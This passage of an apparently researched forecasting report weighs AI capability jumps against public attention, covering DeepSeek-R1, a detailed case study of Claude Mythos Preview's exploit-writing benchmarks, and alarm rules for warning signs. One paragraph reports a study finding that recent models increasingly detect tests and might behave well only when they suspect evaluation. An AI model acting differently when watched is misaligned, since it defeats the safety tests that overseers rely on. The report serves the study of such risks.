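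Amodei also had reasons to play down DeepSeek, since he runs a competitor and was arguing for limits on chip exports to China. But his assessment is supported by Epoch AI's separate estimate that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies in software efficiency. On balance, R1 was slightly behind the trend in capability, and V3 was probably near the trend in training cost, though the conclusion about V3 is less certain.

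R1's price was more unusual. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, 27 times as much. Epoch AI attributes most of this gap to OpenAI's profit margin, so the gap is weak evidence that R1 was a more efficient model. The lower price still mattered for forecasting how widely people would use reasoning models.

One objection is that scores and costs don't capture what was new about DeepSeek's method. A reader's comment on *Dario Amodei On DeepSeek and Export Controls* cites the team behind the ARC Prize, an AI reasoning contest, who considered an intermediate model called R1-Zero "significantly more important than R1". DeepSeek had taught R1-Zero to reason by reinforcement learning, before adding chosen examples to make its reasoning readable. A simpler method could speed up later progress, but it is unclear whether the big American companies already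 knew this one. Either way, the method would be a reason to watch for faster improvement in later models, but it would not move R1 above the trend.

Engineering doesn't easily explain the timing of the attention. Amodei considered V3 "the real innovation", but the panic came a month after V3's release. He suspects that R1 drew so much attention partly because users could see its reasoning, which was hidden in o1. He calls this a user interface choice unrelated to the model.

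Nvidia's fall of about $600 billion in market value reflected investors' expectations about demand for chips, so it is no better as a measure of capability. Cheaper training could reduce that demand or increase it, depending on whether companies save the money or train bigger models. The share price had mostly recovered by February, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

### Six releases side by side

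The next table compares six releases. Distance from the trend is in months, as in the earlier sections, and a plus sign marks models ahead of the trend.

| Release | Distance from the trend | Release lag | Peak attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | About −8 | Developers had a GPT-3.5 model 8 months earlier | More US searches than Taylor Swift |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About −2, very uncertain | 7 months after training ended | Mixed up with the ChatGPT surge |
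| o1, December 2024 | +17 on the old trend | Unknown; preview 3 months earlier | No surge comparable to R1's |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | −2 | Unknown; base model out 25 days earlier | 49 million site visits in a day |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 0 | Unknown | Not in Google's global top ten trending searches for 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | +7 in cybersecurity | At least 2 months; selected partners first | Widespread alarm, though few people could use it |

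The distances depend on the assumptions and the measure used. The distance for ChatGPT assumes that GPT-3.5 was on trend when developers got it in March 2022, and that the further training for ChatGPT did not change its score. The distance for GPT-4 comes from comparing its ECI score with that of GPT-3.5, which has a 90% interval 18 points wide, or about two years of progress at the time. The result is very different on METR's tasks, where GPT-4's time horizon was nine times that of a later GPT-3.5 model. At the average pace between GPT-3 and GPT-4, that would put GPT-4 about nine months ahead of schedule.

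The table compares o1 with the trend for models without reasoning training, because the faster trend had just begun. Against the faster trend, o1 was only about a month and a half ahead. The Mythos Preview figure comes from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which uses a separate cybersecurity index and gives a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

The attention column mixes different kinds of data, so it can't be used to rank attention. Search Engine Journal reports that Gemini was first and DeepSeek sixth on Google's trending list. ChatGPT is missing from the top ten, even though people searched for it more than for YouTube for much of that year. Trending lists favor rapid growth, and ChatGPT was already very popular. A new model inside a famous product, such as GPT-5 in ChatGPT, therefore has much less chance of appearing there than an unknown company's first success.

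Six cases are enough to disprove the rule that a huge surge in attention always means a jump in capability, since ChatGPT and R1 both had such a surge and neither was ahead of the trend. But six cases are far too few to estimate how often the rule fails. Even if ChatGPT and R1 were a random sample of heavily publicised releases, the true share with a real jump could be as high as 78% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). The six cases are not a random sample, since five were included because they were famous, and smaller advances that nobody noticed are missing.

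A better test would run the same Google Trends query for every record-setting model over two years, with the same comparison term and covering the two weeks after each release. At one record every 53 days, that would give about 14 cases, so a correlation between attention and distance from the trend would have to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant. The test would still miss models that the public cannot use, like Mythos Preview.

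### When attention is evidence

When a small gain in capability takes a model past a practical threshold, public attention can reveal a change that tests miss. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. A worker can let a model try it first, but needs 40 minutes to check the result and must then do the task by hand if the model failed. With a success rate of 60%, the average time is 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 64 minutes, so using the model is slower than working by hand. At 70%, the average is 58 minutes, so using it saves time. A benchmark would show an ordinary gain of ten points, while thousands of workers might start using the model in the same month and tell their colleagues about it.

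The threshold is real, but it depends on the task and how long the work takes to check. If checking took 30 minutes, the model would be worth using at any success rate above 50%, and the surge would have come earlier. Such a surge is important for forecasting adoption, but forecasters should still expect the next gain in frontier capability to be of ordinary size.

User reports are most valuable where tests are saturated or don't exist. In judging Mythos Preview, Epoch AI relied partly on accounts from software companies and maintainers, because no unsaturated benchmark measured how well models find flaws in source code. Those accounts are more useful than general excitement on social media because they came from people who knew the work and could compare the model with earlier tools. Amodei told ChinaTalk that many people who misread DeepSeek had not been following the technology and had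 missed many previous steps.

How long attention lasts is also informative. Visits to DeepSeek's website fell by 40% within three days of their peak, as one would expect if many people were only curious. Searches for ChatGPT were still growing more than two years after its launch. This is much better evidence that people found it useful, though OpenAI had replaced the underlying model several times by then.

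When users say that a model can do something new but the benchmarks show nothing unusual, the forecaster can test the claim by collecting the tasks users describe, running the old and new models on them with the same tools and budget, and having someone score the results without knowing which model produced them. If the new model does clearly better, the benchmarks missed something, and these tasks belong in the capability series.

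## A full worked example: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from the public, mainly because of its skill at hacking. Some commentators saw a turning point for computer security, while others suspected the announcement was an advertisement. Much more evidence has come out since, and it supports some parts of Anthropic's claim far better than others.

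### What Anthropic claimed

In its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic claims that AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities" and that Mythos Preview "demonstrates a leap in these cyber skills". These two claims need separate evidence, because a model could reach that level without being a leap if the previous model was nearly as good.

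Both claims cover finding vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in software, and exploiting them. Exploiting a vulnerability means building something that uses it, called an exploit, for instance to run commands that the software should refuse. An attacker needs both abilities, but a model may have only one. A month earlier, Anthropic had called its Claude Opus 4.6 model "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them", as Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recall in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*.

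The *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's technical report on the model, makes the broader claim of "a striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks". A forecaster therefore has to judge separately the model's ability to find vulnerabilities, its ability to exploit them and its general capability.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits. Most outsiders could not try the model. Anthropic also withheld details of nearly all the flaws it had found, because over 99% of them still had no fix. For some of these flaws, it published a hash, a short code calculated from a document, so that anyone can check later that Anthropic had the evidence in April.

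### The jump in exploitation

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, using a version of the ECI's method. Most of these benchmarks test exploitation. Scores had followed a straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out 16 days later, was three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

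These intervals overlap, but that doesn't make the models equal. If GPT-5.5 had come out on 7 April with the same score, it would have been about 3.5 months ahead of the trend, so Mythos Preview led it by another 3.5 months of progress. An error in the trend line would move both models in the same direction and barely change the gap between them.

Much of the jump comes from a few hard tests. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on two tests that appeared after the announcement, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. In both, a model is given known flaws and must write working exploits for them.

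| Test | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: flaws leading to full control of the program, out of 41 | 21 | 0 |
| ExploitGym: flaws exploited, out of 898 | 157 | 15 |
| Anthropic's Firefox test: working exploits | 181 in 250 attempts | 2 in several hundred attempts |
| Simulated attack on a company network: average steps completed, out of 32 | 22 | 16 |

The jump looks enormous in the first three rows, which include only complete successes, but the gain is 38% in the last row, which includes partial progress. A similar contrast appears in Anthropic's own search for crashes in about a thousand open-source projects. Mythos Preview caused two to three times as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6, but it took full control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 took full control of none.

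The Firefox result also makes the jump in capability look much larger than it was. Almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those two, the share of attempts that fully succeeded fell from 72% to about 4%. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably, which is a fairer comparison than their totals of 181 exploits and two.

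The writer Scott Alexander blamed all-or-nothing scoring for the apparent leap and called the progress mostly continuous. Scores on Cybench, an older set of hacking challenges, had risen from 17% to 100% over eighteen months. Mowshowitz replies in *Claude Mythos #3* that complete success is sometimes what matters, because half an exploit is of little use to an attacker. Both points are right. The index is the better guide to the pace of progress, but to predict when an attacker could use a model, it is better to count complete exploits.

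One test in the index, SCONE-bench, may exaggerate the jump. It covers attacks on self-executing financial contracts. Most of the scores Epoch AI used come from a set of 405 contracts, but the 100% score for Mythos Preview appears to come from an updated version with only 12, which Cheng and colleagues describe. Epoch AI lists SCONE-bench among four tests that contributed much of the improvement, so recalculating the index without it would be worthwhile. The jump would probably remain, because the other three tests also show large gains.

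### Why some people saw no difference

At the end of April, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published results in which GPT-5.5 looked about as good as Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the promised head start for defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

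Epoch AI gives two reasons why the comparison was misleading. First, many of the tests people initially used were close to saturated. Mythos Preview, for example, had solved every Cybench challenge Anthropic gave it, on every attempt. Second, some published results came from an early checkpoint, a copy saved before development had finished, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Glasswing partners received a much stronger version in April.

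AISI later tested a newer checkpoint. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the checkpoint completed the network attack in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 did so in three. The checkpoint also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done.

Ten attempts is a small sample, however. By Fisher's exact test, two equally good models would produce a gap of six to three or wider in Mythos Preview's favour about 18% of the time, and a gap of three to zero about 11% of the time. The expert-level tasks don't help rank the two models either. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a score of 73% for Mythos Preview in April. Its score in the comparison with GPT-5.5 was 4.4 points lower, and that change is larger than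 the 2.8-point gap between the two models. The case that Mythos Preview was clearly better than GPT-5.5 therefore rests mainly on the newer exploitation tests.

AISI's simulations were also easier than real attacks on well-run networks. They had no defenders or defensive software, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and AISI had already given the model access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. However, the model was still making progress when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who could afford more tokens might get further.

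AISI's work is still valuable because it does not depend on Anthropic's own testing. It also tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time for this length had already fallen from 8 months to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded the faster trend. Since models from two companies did so within weeks of each other, part of the jump was probably not specific to Anthropic.

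### Correcting for the dates

Mythos Preview has an unusually well-documented release history, though a complicated one.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version |
| March, approximately | Some partners get access |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and Project Glasswing |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends access to about 150 more organisations |
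| 9 June | Anthropic releases a new model as Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for trusted partners |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends both after a US government order |
| 1 July | *Fortune* reports that Fable 5 is back |

Epoch AI's figure of a seven-month lead uses the April date. The February version was weaker, so it would be a mistake to move the same score back to 24 February, which would increase the lead to 8.4 months.

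A correction in the other direction is easier to defend. Companies usually announce a model when they are ready to sell it, but Anthropic announced this one without planning a general release. If it had waited until 9 June, when it released a model of the same class, the April score would have appeared 63 days later and the lead would have been 4.9 months, with an interval of about 1 to 11 months. That is probably the fairer number for comparing Mythos Preview with other companies' releases, and it is still a big jump.

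The June release did not give the public the same hacking ability. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic added safeguards to Fable 5 that block tasks in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity. A forecast of what ordinary users can do should therefore not date public access to Mythos-level hacking from Fable 5's release. GPT-5.5 is a better starting point.

General access to Fable 5 also lasted only three days at first. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*, the company cut off every customer because it could not reliably apply a nationality rule in real time. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are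 back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The models' capabilities did not change, but a chart of the best available model would show a rise, a fall and another rise within a month.

### Better searching or more searching

Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations that had used Mythos Preview and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June.

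But these organisations had also started searching much harder. Even without better tools, 3.6 times as much searching could have produced the May figure, and the credits could have paid for far more than that. Carlini and colleagues made a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD for less than $20,000 and found several dozen flaws. At that price, $100 million would buy 5,000 searches that size, about 100 for each of the original organisations.

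Firefox's security fixes give a rough way to separate the effect of a new model from the effect of more effort. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, estimates that Mozilla made about 25 fixes a month in 2025. That rose to about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when it used Opus 4.6 with new software for organising the search. In April it made 423, of which 271 came from the same kind of search with Mythos Preview. (April's total exceeds the 342 Firefox vulnerability reports that METR counted up to August, presumably because Wiblin's figures count individual fixes.) The monthly number rose 2.6-fold with the search software and Opus 4.6, and the 271 fixes from Mythos Preview were about four times that higher monthly number. This suggests that the new model mattered, but Mozilla may also have run many more searches in April.

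The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, saw a much smaller effect. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. According to Epoch AI, earlier AI scanners had already found what Mythos Preview would have found. If so, curl was in effect a saturated test. METR's count of 36 vulnerability reports for curl by late June makes this less certain. Mythos Preview missed any of those flaws that were in the code when it scanned curl but were discovered only later.

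AISLE, a security start-up, reported that even some small models that anyone can download could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. That weakens the claim that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws, although recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it in a large program. Wiblin says that other people could perhaps have found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD with older models, but nobody did. That is a fair point, but the reason may only be that nobody had paid for a thousand runs.

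Anthropic's internal crash test comes closest to a controlled comparison. Models have to find flaws in source code, and they get some credit for causing a crash. Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of cases. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released seven weeks later, did so in 61.5%, so Mythos Preview's odds of success were about twice as high. This is a clear improvement, but outsiders cannot run the test, and it also measures some skill at exploitation. Mythos Preview's tokens cost five times as much as those of Opus 4.6, so it has to find five times as many flaws per token to find the same number for the same money.

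Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage lies more in judging how serious a flaw is and in raising fewer false alarms. Experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports, but no comparable figure exists for an earlier model. False alarms were already rare in some searches. All 112 Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 found and Anthropic sent to Mozilla turned out to be real.

### Was the jump general?

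On Anthropic's own index, the AECI, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161, as read from a chart in *Over eight months of progress in two*. At the earlier rate of about 15.6 points a year, an eight-point gain would take 6.2 months. Anthropic announced the models two months apart, so the jump is about four months of progress beyond the earlier trend.

The estimate of how much progress sped up depends heavily on where the analyst puts the break between the old and new rates. Anthropic fitted two connected lines and found that the new rate was 1.86 times the old with one break point and 4.3 times with another. The higher figure comes from putting the break at Opus 4.6, which leaves only one later model to determine the new rate. Mythos Preview's score is also uncertain, because Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough to measure it.

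The jump looks smaller when other companies' models are included. Todd cites an estimate that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on the general ECI, which he says is probably slightly too high. Epoch AI's trend line was at about 159.2 on 7 April, so even a score of 161 would be only a month and a half ahead of the trend. The estimate is converted from Anthropic's AECI figures, so the two indices are not independent evidence. They differ mainly in which models they compare Mythos Preview with. Claude models had usually scored below OpenAI's on the general index, and Mythos Preview brought Anthropic roughly level with the leaders.

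Mowshowitz argues that Claude models should be compared with one another, since Mythos Preview probably shares the weaknesses that held back its predecessors on the ECI. By that reasoning, a Claude model that suddenly stops underperforming is a real break from Anthropic's trend. This comparison is right for forecasting Anthropic's progress, but forecasting the world's best score requires comparing models across companies, and by that comparison Mythos Preview was close to trend.

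The most likely cause also points to a one-time jump. Todd infers from the model's price, five times that of Opus, that it is about five times as large, and a company cannot repeat such an increase every few months. He considers an unusually large training run or a statistical fluke more plausible than a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks the model was on trend given its size and the time elapsed, but that the renewed ability to make larger models useful was effectively a break from the trend in itself. Anthropic attributes the gains to human research advances and says it has shared the details only with outside reviewers.

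### The argument about hype

In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus bet that the model was "probably not as bad as they say", while praising Anthropic for holding it back. He quoted a friend in cybersecurity who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and did not know how much human help it had received. That was a strong objection in the first days, but AISI's tests and the new exploitation benchmarks have since answered much of it, at least for exploitation. Marcus also thought it significant that Anthropic wrote so little about overall capability. This is less convincing, because the system card has a full chapter of general benchmark results as well as the AECI. But his conclusion that Mythos Preview was no giant step towards general intelligence agrees with the ECI estimate.

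Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had been among those alarmed. He later put the odds that people had overstated the model's abilities at "50/50", and withdrew his April description of "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". A model that finds serious flaws in every major operating system may still be unable to combine them into a successful attack on a well-protected machine. Wiblin also doubts that the absence of a visible disaster proves much, since safeguards may have worked and many break-ins stay secret for a long time.

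### What later models have shown

Results from later Claude models look more like what would follow a single jump than the start of much faster progress. In June, Mythos 5 scored 36.7% on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic (2026) had judged in May that Opus 4.8 did not exceed Mythos Preview's capabilities. Later in the year, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 met or exceeded Mythos 5 on its cybersecurity tests and substantially beat Opus 5 on almost all of them. The continued gap between the Mythos and Opus models is consistent with model size having caused much of the jump.

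General capability followed a similar pattern. Todd had suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend on the ECI. GPT-5.5 Pro was about a month and a half ahead of trend and Fable 5 less than a month, both within the usual scatter. Fable 5's score of 162.5 also makes it unlikely that the weaker Mythos Preview would have scored far above 161.

Some forecasts based on Mythos Preview now look too high. Todd expected a time horizon of around 40 hours, and *Over eight months of progress in two* calculated 87 hours. In November, METR's best figure for public models was 27 hours, even though several stronger models had come out by then. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so 40 hours remains possible for Mythos Preview, but 87 is very hard to believe.

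Openly downloadable models are getting closer but have not caught up. The AI Security Institute found one that performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, and put it four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for models released earlier. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. On Epoch AI's old cybersecurity trend, an ordinary frontier model would have matched Mythos Preview by about November 2026.

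### Verdict

A forecaster should move dates for expert-level exploitation about five months earlier and leave forecasts of the general AI frontier almost unchanged. Forecasts about finding flaws should move less than those about exploitation, because nobody has published a comparison with equal budgets.

| Part of the claim | Verdict | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| A leap in exploiting flaws | Very likely true | A recalculated index, with every model on the same version of each test, that puts Mythos Preview within a month or two of the trend |
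| A leap in finding flaws | Unproven, though a moderate improvement is likely | A search of the same unexamined code by old and new models on equal budgets, in which Mythos Preview finds several times as many serious flaws |
| Better than all but the most skilled humans | Plausible, but untested in a fair contest | A trial against professional teams with the same software, time and access |
| A leap in general capability | True for Anthropic, but close to trend for the industry | Direct ECI testing that gives Mythos Preview a score well above 161 |
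| A lasting faster pace in hacking ability | Not established | Several later models that keep pulling away from the old trend on an index with enough hard tests |

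## What each kind of jump means for warning signs

A warning sign is an observation that people agree in advance should change a forecast or lead to action. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview would have set off a warning sign about software exploits, but not one about general capability. Claims about both got equal publicity, so a forecaster has to judge capability and attention separately.

### Four combinations

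| Capability jump | Attention jump | Example | What to change | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Mythos Preview, for exploiting flaws | Dates that depend on the ability that jumped | Moving every other date too |
| Yes | No | OpenAI's o1, December 2024 | The same dates, without waiting for publicity | Taking silence as evidence that nothing happened |
| No | Yes | ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1 | Forecasts of use, investment and regulation | Taking fame for progress |
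| No | No | Most releases | Only the routine update of the trend | Overlooking steady progress |

When capability and attention jump together, the publicity rarely confirms the measurements, because most people talking about a model have read the same announcement and few have tested it.

Steady progress is easy to overlook because no single release warrants a response. At 14 points a year, the ECI frontier gains 28 points in two years without any jump. A forecaster therefore needs some warning signs based on a fixed level, such as the frontier reaching 190, as well as signs based on distance above the trend.

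### What other jumps do warn of

A jump in releases, packaging or attention can leave the frontier unchanged and still be a good reason to revise a different forecast.

**Releases** are a warning sign of wider misuse. When a company releases months of held-back progress at once, attackers and defenders get it on the same day, and defenders have had no time to prepare unless the company gave them early access. Forecasts of misuse should start from the date likely misusers can get the model, and account for its safeguards.

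A jump in **packaging** mainly raises the risk of misuse by beginners, so the share of beginners who can complete a task is a better warning sign than an expert's benchmark score.

A jump in public attention often brings investment. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's launch. Money raises capability only after a company has bought chips and trained models on them, so new investment should affect forecasts for later years more than the forecast for the next release.

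Attention also gives policymakers a chance to act, though sometimes a brief one. The rush to DeepSeek's website faded within days, too quickly for a legislature to draft a law. People who already have a proposal can use such a surge, but they should check that the proposal addresses a real problem. A law written in response to the R1 panic might have relied on a misleading account of training costs.

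### When nobody notices a jump

Reasoning models are the best-documented case of a jump that most people missed. The ECI frontier began to rise more than twice as fast with o1-mini in September 2024, but no reasoning model caused a worldwide surge of attention until R1, four and a half months later.

Specialists were slow to confirm the change too. A forecaster could have established the faster rate by April 2025, according to the calculation in the section on testing for a break. But even the earlier of Epoch AI's two studies of the acceleration used data up to December 2025.

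The frontier would reach 200 in late 2035 on the old trend line, but in early 2029 on the new one. A forecaster who missed the break while waiting for headlines would have been planning for a date almost seven years too late.

A jump in capability can go unnoticed if the company keeps the model to itself or puts it inside a familiar product that few people search for. It can also go unnoticed if there are no suitable tests, or if the existing ones can no longer measure the improvement. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI then paused access to the model.

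Tests that models already pass are a particular problem for warning signs about danger. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releases partly by setting an upper bound on a model's risk. For example, if a model fails an easy version of a dangerous task, it probably can't do the real one. Once models pass the easy version, the test no longer provides evidence that they are safe, but it doesn't prove that they are dangerous either. A warning sign based on that test gives no further information after the first pass.

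Models are also getting better at recognising tests. METR's *Notes* summarise a study by Girit, Hariharan and Shor of 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model could pass every alignment test without being safe if it behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, so good results are now weaker evidence of safety.

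A forecaster who finds an unnoticed jump should change the affected dates immediately, publish the evidence, and ask someone else to check it. Forecasters can also make the mistake of explaining every lack of evidence as secrecy. To avoid this, they can decide beforehand what effects a hidden jump should have outside the company, such as a surge in software flaws reported by its partners.

Suppose the forecaster gives a 10% chance that a company has made a hidden jump. Such a surge would follow within three months 60% of the time if the jump is real, and 10% of the time if it is not. If the surge comes, the chance of a hidden jump rises to 40%:

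(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.4

If nothing happens for three months, the chance falls from 10% to about 5%, because the lack of events is evidence too.

### The fire alarm argument

The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people should not expect a public signal before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI is AI that can match people at nearly any mental task. He began with an experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a waiting room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time.

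Yudkowsky concluded that people in a group hesitate mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *What’s a fire alarm for?*, he writes that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but that everyone who hears it knows it is "socially okay to react". He thought no event would do the same for AGI. He also argued that five years before a major technology arrives, even many scientists often still think it is decades away. One reader objected that AI had the opposite problem, because it had been "ten years away" for longer than the reader had been alive.

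In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that she doubted real alarms work mainly by removing embarrassment. She argued that a hesitant group has many other ways to start acting, without one decisive event. The same year, in *Artificial Canaries*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed choosing warning signs in advance. Experts would list AI milestones and map which ones make others possible. A milestone that makes many others possible would serve as a "canary", like the birds miners used to detect bad air, and people could decide how to respond before it was reached.

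Yudkowsky was right that no single achievement would settle whether AGI was close. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists several achievements that people had proposed as signals, including winning at chess and Go, creating art and driving cars. AI systems have now done all of these, but none of these achievements convinced most people that AGI was close. Systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but there was no general agreement about what that meant.

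But Grace was right that a group can start to react without an alarm. ChatGPT helped make concern about advanced AI respectable within months, even though it was not a jump in frontier capability. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The British government hosted an international summit on AI safety that November.

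By 2026 competition seemed to have replaced embarrassment as the main obstacle. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Pachocki called for voluntary slowdowns on 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that autumn. In the smoke experiment nobody gained anything by staying in the room, but an AI company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. Even if an alarm removes the embarrassment, only an agreement or a law can deal with this competition.

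This makes Cremer and Whittlestone's proposal the most useful of the three for forecasters. One weakness, exposed in 2026, is that milestones may arrive in an order that experts don't expect. That November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, while Epoch AI found that no model met its standard for an employee. If a map had placed ordinary office work before famous mathematical problems, a forecaster watching for office work would have had no warning of the proof. Watching several canaries on separate branches of the map would be safer than watching one.

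### Setting an alarm rule

An alarm rule should specify the capability series, the threshold, the confirmation required and the response. Suppose a security team will fix its software faster if AI models become unexpectedly good at writing exploits. It compares each new model's score with the score the trend predicts. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 2.3% of new models will score at least two standard deviations above the trend by chance.

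That sounds rare, but with 20 releases a year the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − 0.023)²⁰ = 37%

The team could instead wait for two such releases in a row. A year of 20 releases contains 19 neighbouring pairs, so the chance of a false alarm falls to about 1%:

19 × 0.023² = 1%

This delays the alarm by at least one release, or about 18 days, and by longer for smaller jumps. After a lasting jump of two standard deviations, each release has only an even chance of passing the threshold. The next table compares four rules and gives the average wait in releases, including the release that sets off the alarm.

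| Rule | False alarm within a year | Wait after a jump of 2 standard deviations | Wait after a jump of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One release 2 above the trend | 37% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Two in a row 2 above | 1% | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Two of any three in a row 2 above | 2% | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| One release 3 above | 3% | 6.3 | 2.0 |

The best rule depends on how much harm false alarms and delays do. The single-release rule produces about 0.45 more false alarms a year than the rule requiring two releases in a row. If the team expects a real jump of two standard deviations once every five years, the single-release rule avoids four releases of waiting per jump, or 0.8 a year on average. It is the better choice if waiting for one more release does more than about 56% (0.45 ÷ 0.8) as much harm as a false alarm.

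The team can also respond in stages. After one high release, it could take steps that need little effort and are easy to reverse, such as checking which systems are exposed and rerunning the tests. It could wait for a second high release before taking steps that need much more effort.

Both the 37% and the 1% are optimistic because they treat each release's error as independent. In practice, several releases can share an error in the trend line, a leaked test or a change in scoring. Suppose the trend line is equally likely to be one standard deviation too high or too low. The chance of a false alarm within a year then rises from 37% to about 50% under the single-release rule, and from 1% to about 17% under the rule requiring two in a row. (If the 2.3% already included the shared error, false alarms would bunch together. The first figure would then fall, but the second would still rise.)

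Requiring a second high-scoring release therefore helps much less when the two releases are related. The second should come from another company, or at least from a different pretraining run. Confirmation by another index may also not be independent, since the two main indices may share the artefact that *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes. A test with different tasks and a different scoring method would provide stronger confirmation.

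### The signs now proposed

The alarm rules above use scores that companies publish when they release a model. Recent proposals would use information from inside the companies, which could give earlier warning but is harder for outsiders to check.

**OpenAI's common limits.** In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the full passage, in which developers would stop at a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring the reasoning that models write out. The proposal therefore covers both when to stop and when to continue, which many warning signs leave open.

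Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. An OpenAI model had already reached 0.76. The remaining fall would take five to six months at the pace METR measured for 2026, or one and a half to two years at the slower average pace since GPT-4. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A loss limit is therefore a general precaution, but a poor guide to when a particular danger will arrive.

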